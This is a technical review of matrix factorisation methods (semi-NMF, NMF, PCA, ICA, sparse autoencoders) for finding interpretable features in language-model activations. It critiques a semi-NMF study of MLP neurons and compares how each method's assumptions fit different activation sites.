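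In one example, Ding and colleagues factorised seven vectors of five numbers each. K-means had grouped the first three together and the last four together. Semi-NMF with two components matched this grouping, giving the first three vectors a larger first coefficient and the last four a larger second coefficient. Its error was 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition, and Ding and colleagues concluded that semi-NMF had improved interpretability without losing accuracy.

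However, all 14 coefficients in the semi-NMF solution are above zero, so the constraint wasn't restricting the fit. We can set ε = 1, which adds each vector's first coefficient to its second and subtracts the second component from the first. The fit is unchanged, but the second coefficient is now larger than the first for all seven vectors, and the two groups are no longer visible. The algorithm starts from a k-means clustering, which may partly explain why its solution agrees with k-means.

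Choosing among the solutions requires another criterion. The change above makes both factors less sparse, because the new coefficients are nonzero wherever either old coefficient was, and the new component generally involves the neurons of both old components. A preference for sparse coefficients or sparse components can therefore rule it out. Gillis and Kumar suggest sparse coefficients as a way to make semi-NMF of non-negative data useful. In the extreme case, where each vector has a single nonzero coefficient equal to 1, the result is again k-means.

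The result also depends on the starting values. Finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even with one component, and for some matrices no best solution exists because the error keeps falling as the wedge spanned by the components widens towards 180 degrees. Gillis and Kumar generated 500 matrices for which the best semi-NMF should be as accurate as the best unconstrained factorisation. With 80 components and 100 iterations, random starts ended with an average error 5.5% above that optimum and k-means starts 1.9% above it, while their own start, derived from the singular value decomposition, reached the optimum. These figures measure only the fit, and two runs with the same error can still return different components.

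### A study of language-model neurons

In an early application to a transformer, Yun and colleagues (2021) factorised the hidden states of BERT, a Google language model. Barez and colleagues describe this method as similar to semi-NMF, with non-negative coefficients and components of either sign. Yun and colleagues used the components mainly to study what linguistic information the layers contained.

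The most detailed application to current models is *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, by Or Shafran, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva, which first appeared in 2025. They factorised MLP activations, recorded after the nonlinear function, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They chose semi-NMF because they wanted additive parts, as in NMF, from activations that can be positive or negative.

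A practical advantage of this site is that multiplying a component by the MLP's second matrix gives the direction the component adds to the residual stream. Each component can therefore be described both as a group of neurons and by its effect on later layers.

Shafran and colleagues trained on only 200 sentences. They drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. If the sentences average 20 tokens, X has about 4,000 rows, far fewer than the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's MLP layers. They fitted 100, 200, 300 and 400 components. They drew the starting coefficients uniformly between 0 and 1 and the starting components from a normal distribution, then applied Ding and colleagues' two updates.

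They also made the components sparse by keeping only the 1% of each component's entries with the largest absolute values at every step and setting the rest to zero. In Llama, that leaves 143 neurons per component. For GPT-2, which has smaller layers, they kept 5%, or about 154 neurons.

This rule largely determines the components. If p and q each use 143 neurons, with none in common, then d_p − εd_q uses 286 and breaks the rule. But the rule assumes that each feature involves a small group of neurons, which non-negativity doesn't imply. Ding and colleagues' convergence proof also no longer applies, because the least-squares update gives the best D for the current C, and setting 99% of D to zero afterwards can raise the error again.

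### Detecting concepts

The first test checked whether components respond to identifiable concepts. GPT-4o-mini read the contexts in which a component had its highest coefficients and described what they had in common. It then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues recorded the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activations. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the average for fitting sentences and the average for neutral ones, so a positive score means the component responds more strongly to its supposed concept than to neutral sentences.

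In Llama and Gemma, more than 75% of the components scored above zero. The concepts included the word "resonate", establishing rules or systems, and historical documentation. Scores were especially high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2, and the researchers suggest this is because few attention layers have mixed the representations by that point. Another possible reason is that early components often respond to single words, as Liu and Han found with ICA, which makes them easy to label.

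A component unrelated to its description should still score above zero about half the time, so the 75% should be compared with 50%. The test also doesn't use semi-NMF's own coefficients, which are fitted jointly across all components to reconstruct each activation vector. Instead, the cosine uses each component's writing direction as if it were a reading direction, and other features can interfere with the result.

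Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF's scores with those of two kinds of SAE. The first were public SAEs from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, which other groups had trained on MLP outputs. The second were small SAEs with 100 components, which the researchers trained themselves on the same 200 sentences. Semi-NMF scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it scored higher than the small ones.

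Neither comparison is quite even. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the sentences that semi-NMF learned from and those in the test, whereas the public SAEs were trained on far broader data. The public SAEs also used descriptions from Neuronpedia, while semi-NMF's descriptions came from its own coefficients, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of semi-NMF's advantage. The small SAEs were trained on only 200 sentences. Weak sparsity penalties produced components that were active almost everywhere, and strong ones produced many that were never active. The researchers trained 252 SAEs and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints to find usable settings, but the results may still reflect the difficulty of training SAEs on tiny data sets more than a general difference between the two methods.

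Scores generally rose with the number of components, except in one middle layer of Gemma, where they fell. With 400 components, there are two per training sentence, so a component can fit the wording of one or two sentences, receive an equally narrow description and pass the test easily. Higher scores with more components are therefore weak evidence that the network has that many features.

### Steering the output

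The second test was causal. The researchers gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified either a component or its negative while the model wrote a continuation. They used seven strengths, set by how far the intervention shifted the model's predictions, and generated eight continuations for each combination of strength and sign, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the component's concept and one for fluency. The main result is the harmonic mean of the two ratings for the best combination.

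This test also included difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation over sentences without a concept from the average over sentences with it. The researchers had 72 sentences of each kind written for every concept. With 100 components, semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer they tested, and it often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues argue that subtracting averages picks up unrelated content from the example sentences, especially in early layers, where token activations contain little context.

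This is the study's strongest result, because a factorisation can fit the activations without changing what the model writes. The effects are modest in absolute terms. In Llama, the average combined rating was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23, out of a maximum of 2, and components varied widely around these averages. The automated ratings seem sound, since human ratings of 50 examples correlated with them at 0.8.

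The labelling method favours semi-NMF over difference-in-means in the later layers, where the researchers labelled each component by the words that its output direction most promotes or suppresses. Amplifying the component strengthens those same effects, so the test partly repeats the labelling. Difference-in-means had to reproduce a concept described from another method's component. The researchers labelled SAE components in the same way as semi-NMF components, so the labelling doesn't explain why semi-NMF beat the SAEs.

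Trying both signs also makes the test harder to interpret for semi-NMF. A non-negative coefficient can only add a component's direction, so if the negative direction gives the better text, the component has steered the model in a way that never occurs in the factorisation. The researchers allowed both signs because some components may suppress a concept, and they did so for every method, which keeps the comparison fair. But the published scores don't separate the two signs, so we don't know how often the positive direction was better.

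### What changed with the settings

Shafran and colleagues reran the Llama experiments with other starting values and with looser sparsity rules. The table shows their scores averaged over the six layers they tested for detection and the five they tested for steering.

| Starting values | Entries kept per component | Detection score | Steering and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 1.70 | 0.29 |
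| Singular value decomposition | 1% | 1.69 | 0.27 |
| K-means | 1% | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| Random | 5% | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| Random | 10% | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The starting values hardly affected the scores, but they did affect the running time. On average, k-means starts needed about 1,500 iterations, starts from the singular value decomposition 2,500, and random starts 3,300. The researchers conclude that the method is robust to initialisation, which is true of its average scores. They didn't report whether different starts led to the same components. That question is more important because the method's constraint doesn't determine the components uniquely, so two quite different sets could both score 1.7.

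Sparsity mattered more, at least for steering, where keeping 1% was as good as or better than the looser rules in every layer. The detection results are less clear, although the researchers conclude that 1% is best on both tests. Keeping 10% gave higher detection scores than keeping 1% in four of the six layers, and the variation between components was much larger than any of these differences. The steering result suggests that small groups of neurons are more effective for controlling the model's output than larger ones, but it doesn't show that the network organises its features in groups of that size.

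### Neurons for days of the week

Shafran and colleagues also studied how components share neurons, using a separate data set of 200 generated sentences about units of time. Some of the components matched individual days of the week. For each component, they marked the neurons with the largest entries, then counted how many of these neurons each pair of components shared. The seven day components shared many neurons with each other and few with randomly chosen components. The Saturday and Sunday components overlapped more with each other than with those for the working days.

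They then intervened on the neurons in GPT-2 Large. They called the neurons shared by all seven days the base, and those that belonged to only one day that day's exclusive neurons. They amplified each group after the words "I think that" and measured how the logits of the seven day names changed. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.

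Amplifying the base raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying a day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by between 0.5 (Tuesday) and 4.5 (Thursday) and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. Monday's neurons, for instance, raised Monday's logit by 2.0 and lowered every other day's by between 0.1 and 1.2. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday's logit by only 0.6, and Saturday's raised Sunday's by only 0.7.

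The results for exclusive neurons are convincing because each group singles out its own day among seven similar words. The factorisation found these groups without any labels, and the evidence comes from changing neurons rather than from how well the factorisation fits. The result for the base is harder to interpret because probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and the researchers report logits only for the days. If the same intervention raised the logits of all other words by a similar amount, the days would be no more likely than before. It would help to have a control with equally many neurons chosen at random, and another with the neurons most active on day names. The second control might yield much the same groups without any factorisation.

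This is also an easy case, because day names are single words that occur in similar sentences, and the data set was almost entirely about them. The same analysis of a broad collection of text might not give each day its own component.

### Merging components into a hierarchy

To find broader concepts, the researchers factorised the components themselves. After the first factorisation, X ≈ C₀D₀, they treated D₀ as a new data matrix and factorised it as D₀ ≈ C₁D₁ with fewer components, so that each fine component is a sum of coarser ones with non-negative coefficients. They repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 components and finally adjusted all the factors together. In GPT-2 Small, one weekend component combined the components for Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend", and higher levels combined the days further.

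Shafran and colleagues see this as the reverse of feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one. They suggest that splitting may reflect how the network builds specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than a flaw in SAE training. That is possible, but factorising 400 components into 200 has to merge some of them whatever the network does. The merges are evidence for this explanation only if the merged components belong together, and the researchers selected the published example trees by hand.

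Stacking factorisations also adds ambiguity. In their survey of deep factorisations, De Handschutter and colleagues note that every pair of neighbouring factors has the same ambiguity as C and D, so without constraints the layers are highly non-unique. Requiring C₀ and C₁ to be non-negative limits this somewhat, but it still allows the change with ε described above, which now applies to the coarse components too, so a different tree might fit equally well.

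In a larger test, the researchers measured whether a coarse component, the parent, has the same effects as the fine components under it, its children. They fitted 500 fine components and 200 coarse ones using 873 generated sentences about objects and their parts. They then amplified each component separately on 20 prompts and listed the words whose logits rose most. On average, the parent's top 50 words included 46% of its children's top ten words in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated components. The children's lists hardly overlapped with each other.

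Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchies are properties of the network and not artefacts of the method. The random baseline is too weak for that conclusion, because the method builds each child partly out of its parent. The two directions are therefore similar by construction, and similar directions tend to promote similar words. A fairer baseline would merge the same fine components by a different rule and measure the overlap again.

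### Would PCA or ICA have done as well?

Shafran and colleagues left PCA and ICA out of their comparisons because earlier studies had found them weaker than SAEs in causal tests. Other evidence is more mixed. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most methods, including SAEs, in a 2025 benchmark of steering and concept detection, but outperformed SAEs in some tests of locating information inside a model. Liu and Han's probing results also make ICA look stronger than it did when Shafran and colleagues excluded it.

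Even if SAEs had always beaten PCA and ICA elsewhere, we couldn't infer that semi-NMF would beat PCA and ICA here, because the earlier comparisons used different SAEs and layers and far more data. PCA needs little data, so it might easily outperform SAEs trained on 200 sentences.

The omission leaves the role of non-negativity untested. Semi-NMF differs from PCA and ICA in requiring non-negative coefficients, but in this study it also had a rule that kept only 1% of each component's entries. The researchers varied this rule but never removed the non-negativity constraint. A direct test would apply the same 1% rule to ICA components, or to a factorisation with coefficients of either sign, and run the same steering experiment. Without that test, we can't rule out that the good steering results may come mainly from the sparse groups of neurons. The SAE comparison supports this possibility. Non-negativity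 can't explain why semi-NMF did better than the small SAEs trained on the same activations, because SAE coefficients are never negative either.

We also don't know how well the approach scales. The published experiments use at most 500 components, and Shafran and colleagues say that larger dictionaries would need further engineering. Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but say that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

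## Matching the assumptions to ReLU, GELU, gated and residual-stream activations

Researchers who factorise language-model activations often choose semi-NMF because it allows the data to contain negative values. Shafran and colleagues gave this reason for MLP activations, and Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) gave it for the residual stream in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*. But activation sites differ in more than sign. Individual coordinates have a role in the computation at some sites and may be arbitrary at others, and a large mean or a few extreme values can dominate the data.

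### Which sites produce negative numbers

ReLU never produces negative outputs. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) therefore described NMF as "naturally applicable" to image networks that use it.

Two smoother functions have largely replaced ReLU in transformers:

GELU(t) = tΦ(t) and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that both are negative for every negative input and return towards zero as the input falls further. GELU's lowest value is about −0.17, at t = −0.75, and SiLU's is about −0.28, at t = −1.28.

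Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies the SiLU of one linear function of the input (the gate) by a second linear function of the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as typical of modern language models. "After the nonlinearity" can therefore mean either the SiLU output, which is never below −0.28, or the product, which can have either sign and any size. Residual-stream values can also have either sign and any size.

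Small negative values can matter to the network. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron linked to the word "again" that, in some contexts, works through a negative SiLU value. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that reversing the sign of the negative outputs in 2% of neurons, chosen by a score based on the shape of their distributions, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 6.50 to 2277. Setting the same values to zero did much less damage.

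### The negative share limits NMF

NMF's reconstruction CD has no negative entries. Where an entry of X is negative, the closest possible reconstruction is zero, and the squared error is then the square of that entry. Adding up these errors gives

‖X − CD‖² ≥ ‖X⁻‖²,

where X⁻ contains the sizes of the negative entries and zeros elsewhere. Dividing by ‖X‖² shows that NMF's relative squared error cannot fall below the negative share of X, which is the sum of squares of its negative entries divided by the sum of squares of all its entries. Adding components doesn't help. A user can compute the negative share in one pass over the data, before fitting anything.

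The negative share, meaning the fraction of the total squared activation that comes from negative values, is one half for data symmetric about zero. For a GELU neuron with standard normal inputs, it is about 2%, because negative outputs contribute 0.0080 of the average squared output of 0.425. For SiLU with the same inputs, it is about 6%. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) states that NMF cannot be applied to transformers because GELU produces negative activations. This would be too strong if the inputs were standard normal, since NMF could still reach an error of about 2%.

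In a trained network, however, the inputs are often mostly negative. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, sampled 400 GELU neurons in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. The median neuron had a positive output at only 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in an untrained copy. If inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −1.43 and standard deviation 1, they are also positive 7.6% of the time, and GELU's negative share is about 34%.

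That figure could be far too high for a real layer, because activations often have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A single output of 5 contributes as much to the sum of squares as about 860 outputs at GELU's minimum. The two calculations show only that the share can vary widely, so it has to be measured.

In a gated MLP, if the linear factor is symmetric about zero and independent of the gate, the product is also symmetric, so half its values are negative. But in the blocks of Llama 2 7B that create very large activations, Sun and colleagues found neurons whose two linear functions are nearly parallel. The product is then close to a square, so its sign hardly varies.

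The sign of a gated neuron is also partly a convention. Reversing the signs of its linear factor and of the weights applied to its output flips the sign of its activations without changing the function the network computes. A user could therefore flip every neuron whose negative share is above one half before applying NMF. This lowers the negative share of X without losing information, though the remaining share may still be large.

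### Clipping, shifting and splitting

There are three common ways to make signed data acceptable to NMF, and each changes the data. Take the activation vector (2, −1).

**Clipping** sets negative entries to zero, so (2, −1) becomes (2, 0). *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) clips activations before applying NMF to five image classifiers. Clipping changes nothing at a ReLU layer, but at other sites it removes information. The vectors (2, −1) and (2, −3) become identical, and two opposite vectors become perpendicular because they no longer share an active coordinate. Clipping doesn't avoid the error bound either, because even when the error on the clipped data is zero, the error on the original X includes everything that clipping removed.

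**Shifting** adds a constant to every entry, so adding 3 to (2, −1) gives (5, 2). The constant acts like a feature present on every token, so NMF can divide it among the components, as it divided the torso in the stick-figure test. Shifting also removes most of the zeros that a unique NMF factorization depends on.

The most negative entry determines how large the shift must be. If most entries have a standard deviation of 1 and one entry is −1,000, the shift is 1,000. The constant accounts for about 99.9999% of the sum of squares, so a single component fits the shifted data almost perfectly without revealing anything about the network.

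*Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (2023) proposes Shift-NMF, which uses the shift during fitting but reconstructs the original data. Its factors are still non-negative, so the error bound still applies. The method is reasonable when negative values are measurement noise, but a network's negative activations aren't noise.

**Splitting** gives each neuron two columns, one for positive values and one for the sizes of negative values. The vector becomes (2, 0, 0, 1). Nothing is lost, and the negative share falls to zero. If NMF returns components D₁ for the positive columns and D₂ for the negative ones, then

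X ≈ C(D₁ − D₂),

which has the form of semi-NMF. The difference is that features can no longer cancel. Suppose that one feature adds (1, 1) and another adds (1, −1), so both together give (2, 0). Semi-NMF can fit these three vectors with the two features. After splitting, the vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0), which are linearly independent, so NMF needs three components. Splitting therefore suits features that never push the same neuron in opposite directions.

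*LILA* (2026) applied NMF to weight matrices to decide which parts of a language model to remove, using splitting and absolute values to make the matrices non-negative. Replacing NMF with the singular value decomposition lowered accuracy by up to 15.3 percentage points under one of the paper's criteria. This result supports using non-negativity to choose what to prune, but not to find features in activations.

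### Non-negative outputs without non-negative parts

ReLU outputs are non-negative, as NMF requires of X, but they need not be sums of non-negative parts. Features combine before the ReLU, so one feature may switch off a neuron that another would have switched on.

For example, suppose a is 1 for legal text and b is 1 for text inside quotation marks, and both are 0 otherwise. Neuron 1 outputs ReLU(a), and neuron 2 outputs ReLU(a − b). Legal text gives (1, 1) outside quotation marks and (1, 0) inside them, and all other text gives (0, 0). The quotation feature's only effect is to subtract (0, 1) from the outputs for legal text.

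NMF can fit this data perfectly with two components, but neither can be the quotation feature, because that feature contributes negatively to the activations. One component has to be (1, 0), for the same reason as in the earlier two-neuron example, and here it means "legal text inside quotation marks". Semi-NMF could return (1, 1) for legal text and (0, −1) for quotation marks, although its constraint doesn't force this solution.

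ReLU can also create activity that no single feature produces. Suppose two features, with values a and b of 0 or 1, each activate their own neuron, and a third neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), which is positive only when both features are present. The nonzero activation vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which are linearly independent, so an exact fit without centring needs three components for two features. This problem affects every method that models activations as a sum.

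PCA also has difficulty with ReLU activations because its components must be perpendicular, and two non-negative directions are perpendicular only if they share no active neurons. If features add non-negative amounts to the neurons, PCA can recover them only if each feature has its own group of neurons.

### Which changes of basis each method respects

We can describe the same activations in other coordinates by replacing X with XM, where M is an invertible d-by-d matrix. A method respects this change if its coefficients stay the same and its components change from D to DM. The table shows which changes each method respects, counting reflections as rotations.

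| Method | When the fit is exact | When the fit is approximate |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Rotations | Rotations |
| ICA | Any invertible map | Rotations, if PCA first reduces the dimensions |
| Semi-NMF without a sparsity rule | Any invertible map | Rotations |
| NMF | Reordering and positive rescaling of coordinates | Reordering of coordinates |

ICA and semi-NMF place conditions only on the coefficients, which stay the same when D absorbs M. If the fit is approximate, however, M can change which solution is best. Squared error gives every coordinate equal weight, so stretching a coordinate makes errors there count more.

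NMF also needs D to remain non-negative. Applying M or its inverse is guaranteed to preserve non-negativity only if neither matrix has a negative entry, and the only such matrices reorder coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers. A 45-degree rotation, for example, can turn (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71).

Additional steps can reduce the range of transformations under which a method finds equivalent components. Liu and Han normalised rows before ICA, which depends on the rows' lengths, so their version finds equivalent components only under rotations. The rule that keeps 1% of each component's entries makes semi-NMF depend on the neuron basis. Parekh and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the coefficients and limited each component's length to at most one. Rotations affect neither the penalty nor the limit, so their version suits the residual stream better.

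A method should ideally be compatible with the same changes of coordinates as the network. ReLU commutes with reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, which are exactly the changes that preserve an exact NMF fit. GELU commutes only with reordering, because GELU(2t) isn't 2GELU(t). Both functions act on each neuron separately, so the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that their coordinates have a significance that other directions lack. A component that involves only a few neurons is therefore meaningful at an MLP site.

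### Does the residual stream have a privileged basis?

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why we might expect the residual stream to have no privileged basis. Layers read from the stream and write to it through full matrices. If we transformed the stream by an invertible matrix and adjusted the layers' matrices to match, the network would compute the same function in different coordinates.

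Normalisation limits this freedom. Many models divide each residual-stream vector by its root mean square before a layer reads it (RMSNorm). Rotating the vectors doesn't affect this step, but stretching them more in some directions than others does. PCA's reliance on angles is therefore acceptable here, but NMF's reliance on particular coordinates is not.

Real networks favour some coordinates anyway. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had at least one value with a magnitude above 6. The researchers also measured kurtosis across the coordinates of a single token, whereas ICA measures it across tokens. If features pointed in random directions, this kurtosis should be 3, the Gaussian value. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

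To find the cause, they replaced the model's normalisation with RMSNorm, which treats all rotations of the coordinates alike, but the outliers remained. Rotating all the matrices of a trained model hardly changed its loss, so the finished network didn't depend on its original coordinates.

In another experiment, the researchers placed a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers during training. The model learned equally well. The stream's kurtosis was 3, but the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates the layers used. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails almost disappeared.

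This led them to suspect Adam, a training algorithm that scales each parameter's update separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the parameters are stored. They did not consider this proven, but later work supports it. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* found no privileged basis in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) nearly eliminated the outliers by computing Adam's averages in rotated coordinates.

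Residual-stream coordinates are not all alike, since a few carry unusually large values. But these values are apparently a side effect of training, and networks work equally well without them, so they don't make the coordinates good candidates for features. There is also no evidence that a negative value means less of a feature than zero does. NMF would need coordinates to correspond to features and their signs to have this meaning.

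### Massive activations

The largest outliers, known as massive activations, can dominate a factorisation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical value and occur in fixed coordinates, such as 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues report that they occur on very few tokens and that the affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed proportions. One or two early blocks introduce them, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In the layers between, the affected tokens have nearly constant activation vectors.

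A rare event of this size can outweigh everything else in PCA. Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1, and one token in 1,024 has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate. That event adds about 8,780 to the total variance of 4,096, so the first component holds 68% of the variance and describes a single kind of token. If the event produces large values in several coordinates in fixed proportions, one component can capture them all, which increases its share further.

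ICA can in theory handle such a source, since it is far from Gaussian, but extreme vectors can make the model harder to fit. Semi-NMF can also represent it, as a fixed direction with a positive coefficient. However, squared error gives these few tokens almost all the weight, so semi-NMF's other components may fit poorly.

Researchers can exclude the positions where massive activations usually occur, as Tuomi did with the first 16 positions of every document. But massive activations are still part of the computation. *Transient Reserves* clamped the three main coordinates in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and the loss rose in every model, although the test used only eight sequences. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models a separate channel for their output, and the massive activations reappeared inside it. A study that excludes the affected tokens should therefore limit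 its claims to the remaining tokens.

### Non-zero means and unequal variances

Activation vectors in the residual stream are rarely centred on zero. Tuomi found that over most of Phi-2, the mean vector's length was 33% to 44% of the average length of the activation vectors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that random pairs of activation vectors had average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages shared the most. If every vector is scaled to length one, the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean, so the mean accounted for 86% to 99% of the sum of squares in the scaled data.

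These figures come from different models and layers. Massive activations, which Tuomi mostly excluded, may also explain some of the gap. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged activations for each type of token and again found a large offset. In GPT-2's last layer, these averages were only about 0.3 times as far from their common centre as the centre was from zero.

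PCA and ICA subtract the mean activation. NMF keeps it, and semi-NMF usually does too, so one of their components may describe the mean, or every component may include part of it. Centring the data before semi-NMF avoids this, but all-zero coefficients then represent the average activation vector instead of the zero vector.

The mean also affects what the network computes. When Tuomi removed each activation vector's projection on the mean direction at layer 10 of Phi-2, the fraction of MLP activations above 0.5 rose about ninefold. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction had little effect. The mean normally keeps most neurons below their threshold, so someone who examines only centred components may miss an important part of the computation.

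The mean also depends on the text. Tuomi found a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 between the mean directions for different sets of prose, but 0.76 to 0.84 between those for prose and code. Subtracting a common mean from a mixture of prose and code leaves a difference between the two groups, which PCA may return as a component. Splitting the data by type would show whether a component describes anything beyond this difference.

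Recent measurements in the residual stream also cast doubt on PCA's use of variance to rank directions by importance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studied a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Averaged over tasks, it accounted for 7.5% of the variance at layer 25, while the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it accounted for 27%. On one task, the figures were 1% and 33%.

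*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction for predicting the next token was nearly perpendicular to the main variance directions in the models tested. Even in the last layer, the angle was between 73 and 82 degrees, depending on the prompts. A few leading principal components can therefore miss most of what determines the prediction. The result doesn't show that networks learn to avoid high-variance directions, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

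The multilingual comparison gives another example. In one group of its 21 models, PCA retaining 98% of the variance kept just two components at the layers in question, whether the model had 1,024 or 5,120 dimensions. According to the study, language identity had moved to other directions rather than disappeared.

### Correlated, circular and superposed features

Correlated features violate the conditions that PCA and ICA place on coefficients, and so do mutually exclusive features unless they are rare. How features co-occur depends on the text as well as the network, so no choice of activation site removes the problem. NMF and semi-NMF allow any correlation, but NMF has no unique factorization when features are nested, meaning that one is active only when another is.

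The effect can be modest. In Phi-2, Tuomi compared mutually exclusive classes of tokens, such as digits, beginnings of words and continuations of words. Each class had its own mean, but the classes explained only 2% to 4% of the variance around the overall mean. Topics and languages might explain more, and a class can be important even if it explains little of the variance.

Some features may need more than one direction. Shafran and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025) among the work that challenges the idea of one direction per concept. The best-known example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle. Suppose the seven days are equally frequent and evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero, and all other tokens are at zero in the circle's plane. The variance is then the same in every direction within that plane, so PCA returns two arbitrary perpendicular components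 there.

ICA also fails on a circle. The circle's two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because knowing one limits the possible values of the other. For the seven days, the excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, however rare the days are, so a search based on kurtosis cannot single out one rotation. PCA and ICA can find the plane, but labeling either component alone would be misleading.

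Non-negative combinations of two components cover less than a half-turn, so semi-NMF needs at least three components to cover the circle. A sparse solution could have one component for each day, which would detect the days correctly but treat them as seven separate parts. Only the angles between the components would show the order of the days. The seven components for days that Shafran and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a circle but don't demonstrate one. In ReLU activations, the circle would have to be offset from zero to avoid negative values, and NMF would have to divide that offset among its components.

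In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. PCA and standard ICA return at most one component per dimension, so they cannot recover every feature. NMF and semi-NMF can return more components than dimensions, but a good fit is then weak evidence that the components match the features, and both methods need a further assumption, such as sparse coefficients, to select the features.

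NMF also excludes some feature arrangements that superposition allows. Two non-negative components are never more than 90 degrees apart, so NMF cannot represent three features 120 degrees apart or two features in opposite directions. Semi-NMF can represent these directions, but its sign constraint doesn't distinguish them from other directions.

### Sites compared with assumptions

The table lists the assumptions that depend most on the activation site. ICA requires features to be independent, but whether they are depends too much on the text to give an answer for each site.

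| Site | No negative entries (NMF) | Individual coordinates matter (NMF, semi-NMF with sparse components) | Features add positive amounts (NMF, semi-NMF) | Perpendicular features, ordered by variance (PCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU outputs | Always true | True | Fails when one feature switches off another's neurons; semi-NMF can sometimes represent this | Fails for non-negative features that share neurons |
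| GELU outputs | Approximate; measure the negative share | True | As for ReLU, with small negative values that may matter | Doubtful when features share neurons |
| SiLU gate, before multiplication | Approximate; measure the negative share | True | As for GELU | As for GELU |
| Gated MLP, after multiplication | False; the share is one half if the data are symmetric | True, but each neuron's sign is a convention | Possible for semi-NMF; NMF needs preprocessing | No architectural reason to expect it |
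| Residual stream | False | Doubtful; outlier coordinates are special but need not be features | Possible for semi-NMF, though the mean complicates it | Rotations cause no problem, but massive activations can dominate the variance |

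## Which components look interpretable under each constraint

A component can be easy to label even when the activations violate the method's assumptions, so researchers test interpretability separately. Some ask people or language models to describe the components. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether components help a reader predict what a classifier will do. The table lists five studies that ran at least two of the methods on the same activations. Some also included k-means, SAEs or the singular value decomposition (SVD).

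| Study | Model and site | Methods | k | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, 2023 | Three image classifiers, last layer before the output | PCA, NMF, k-means | About 20 | Error, sparsity, stability |
| Parekh and colleagues, 2024 | OPT-6.7B inside a captioning model, residual stream | PCA, semi-NMF, k-means | 20 | Match between a component's words and images |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, MLP activations | PCA, ICA, SAE | PCA: enough for 95% of the variance; ICA: four times the number of neurons, according to the paper | Automated explanation, ablation |
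| Poché and colleagues, 2025 | DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B, last layer before the output | PCA, ICA, NMF, SVD, SAE | 3 to 500 | Predicting the classifier |
| Katuwal and colleagues, 2026 | Three networks for wearable sensors, one vector per participant | PCA, ICA, NMF | 256 | Links to health conditions, transfer between networks |

None of these studies includes all four methods. They compare semi-NMF only with PCA and k-means, so any ranking of semi-NMF against ICA or NMF has to combine results from separate experiments.

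### Top examples that share a theme

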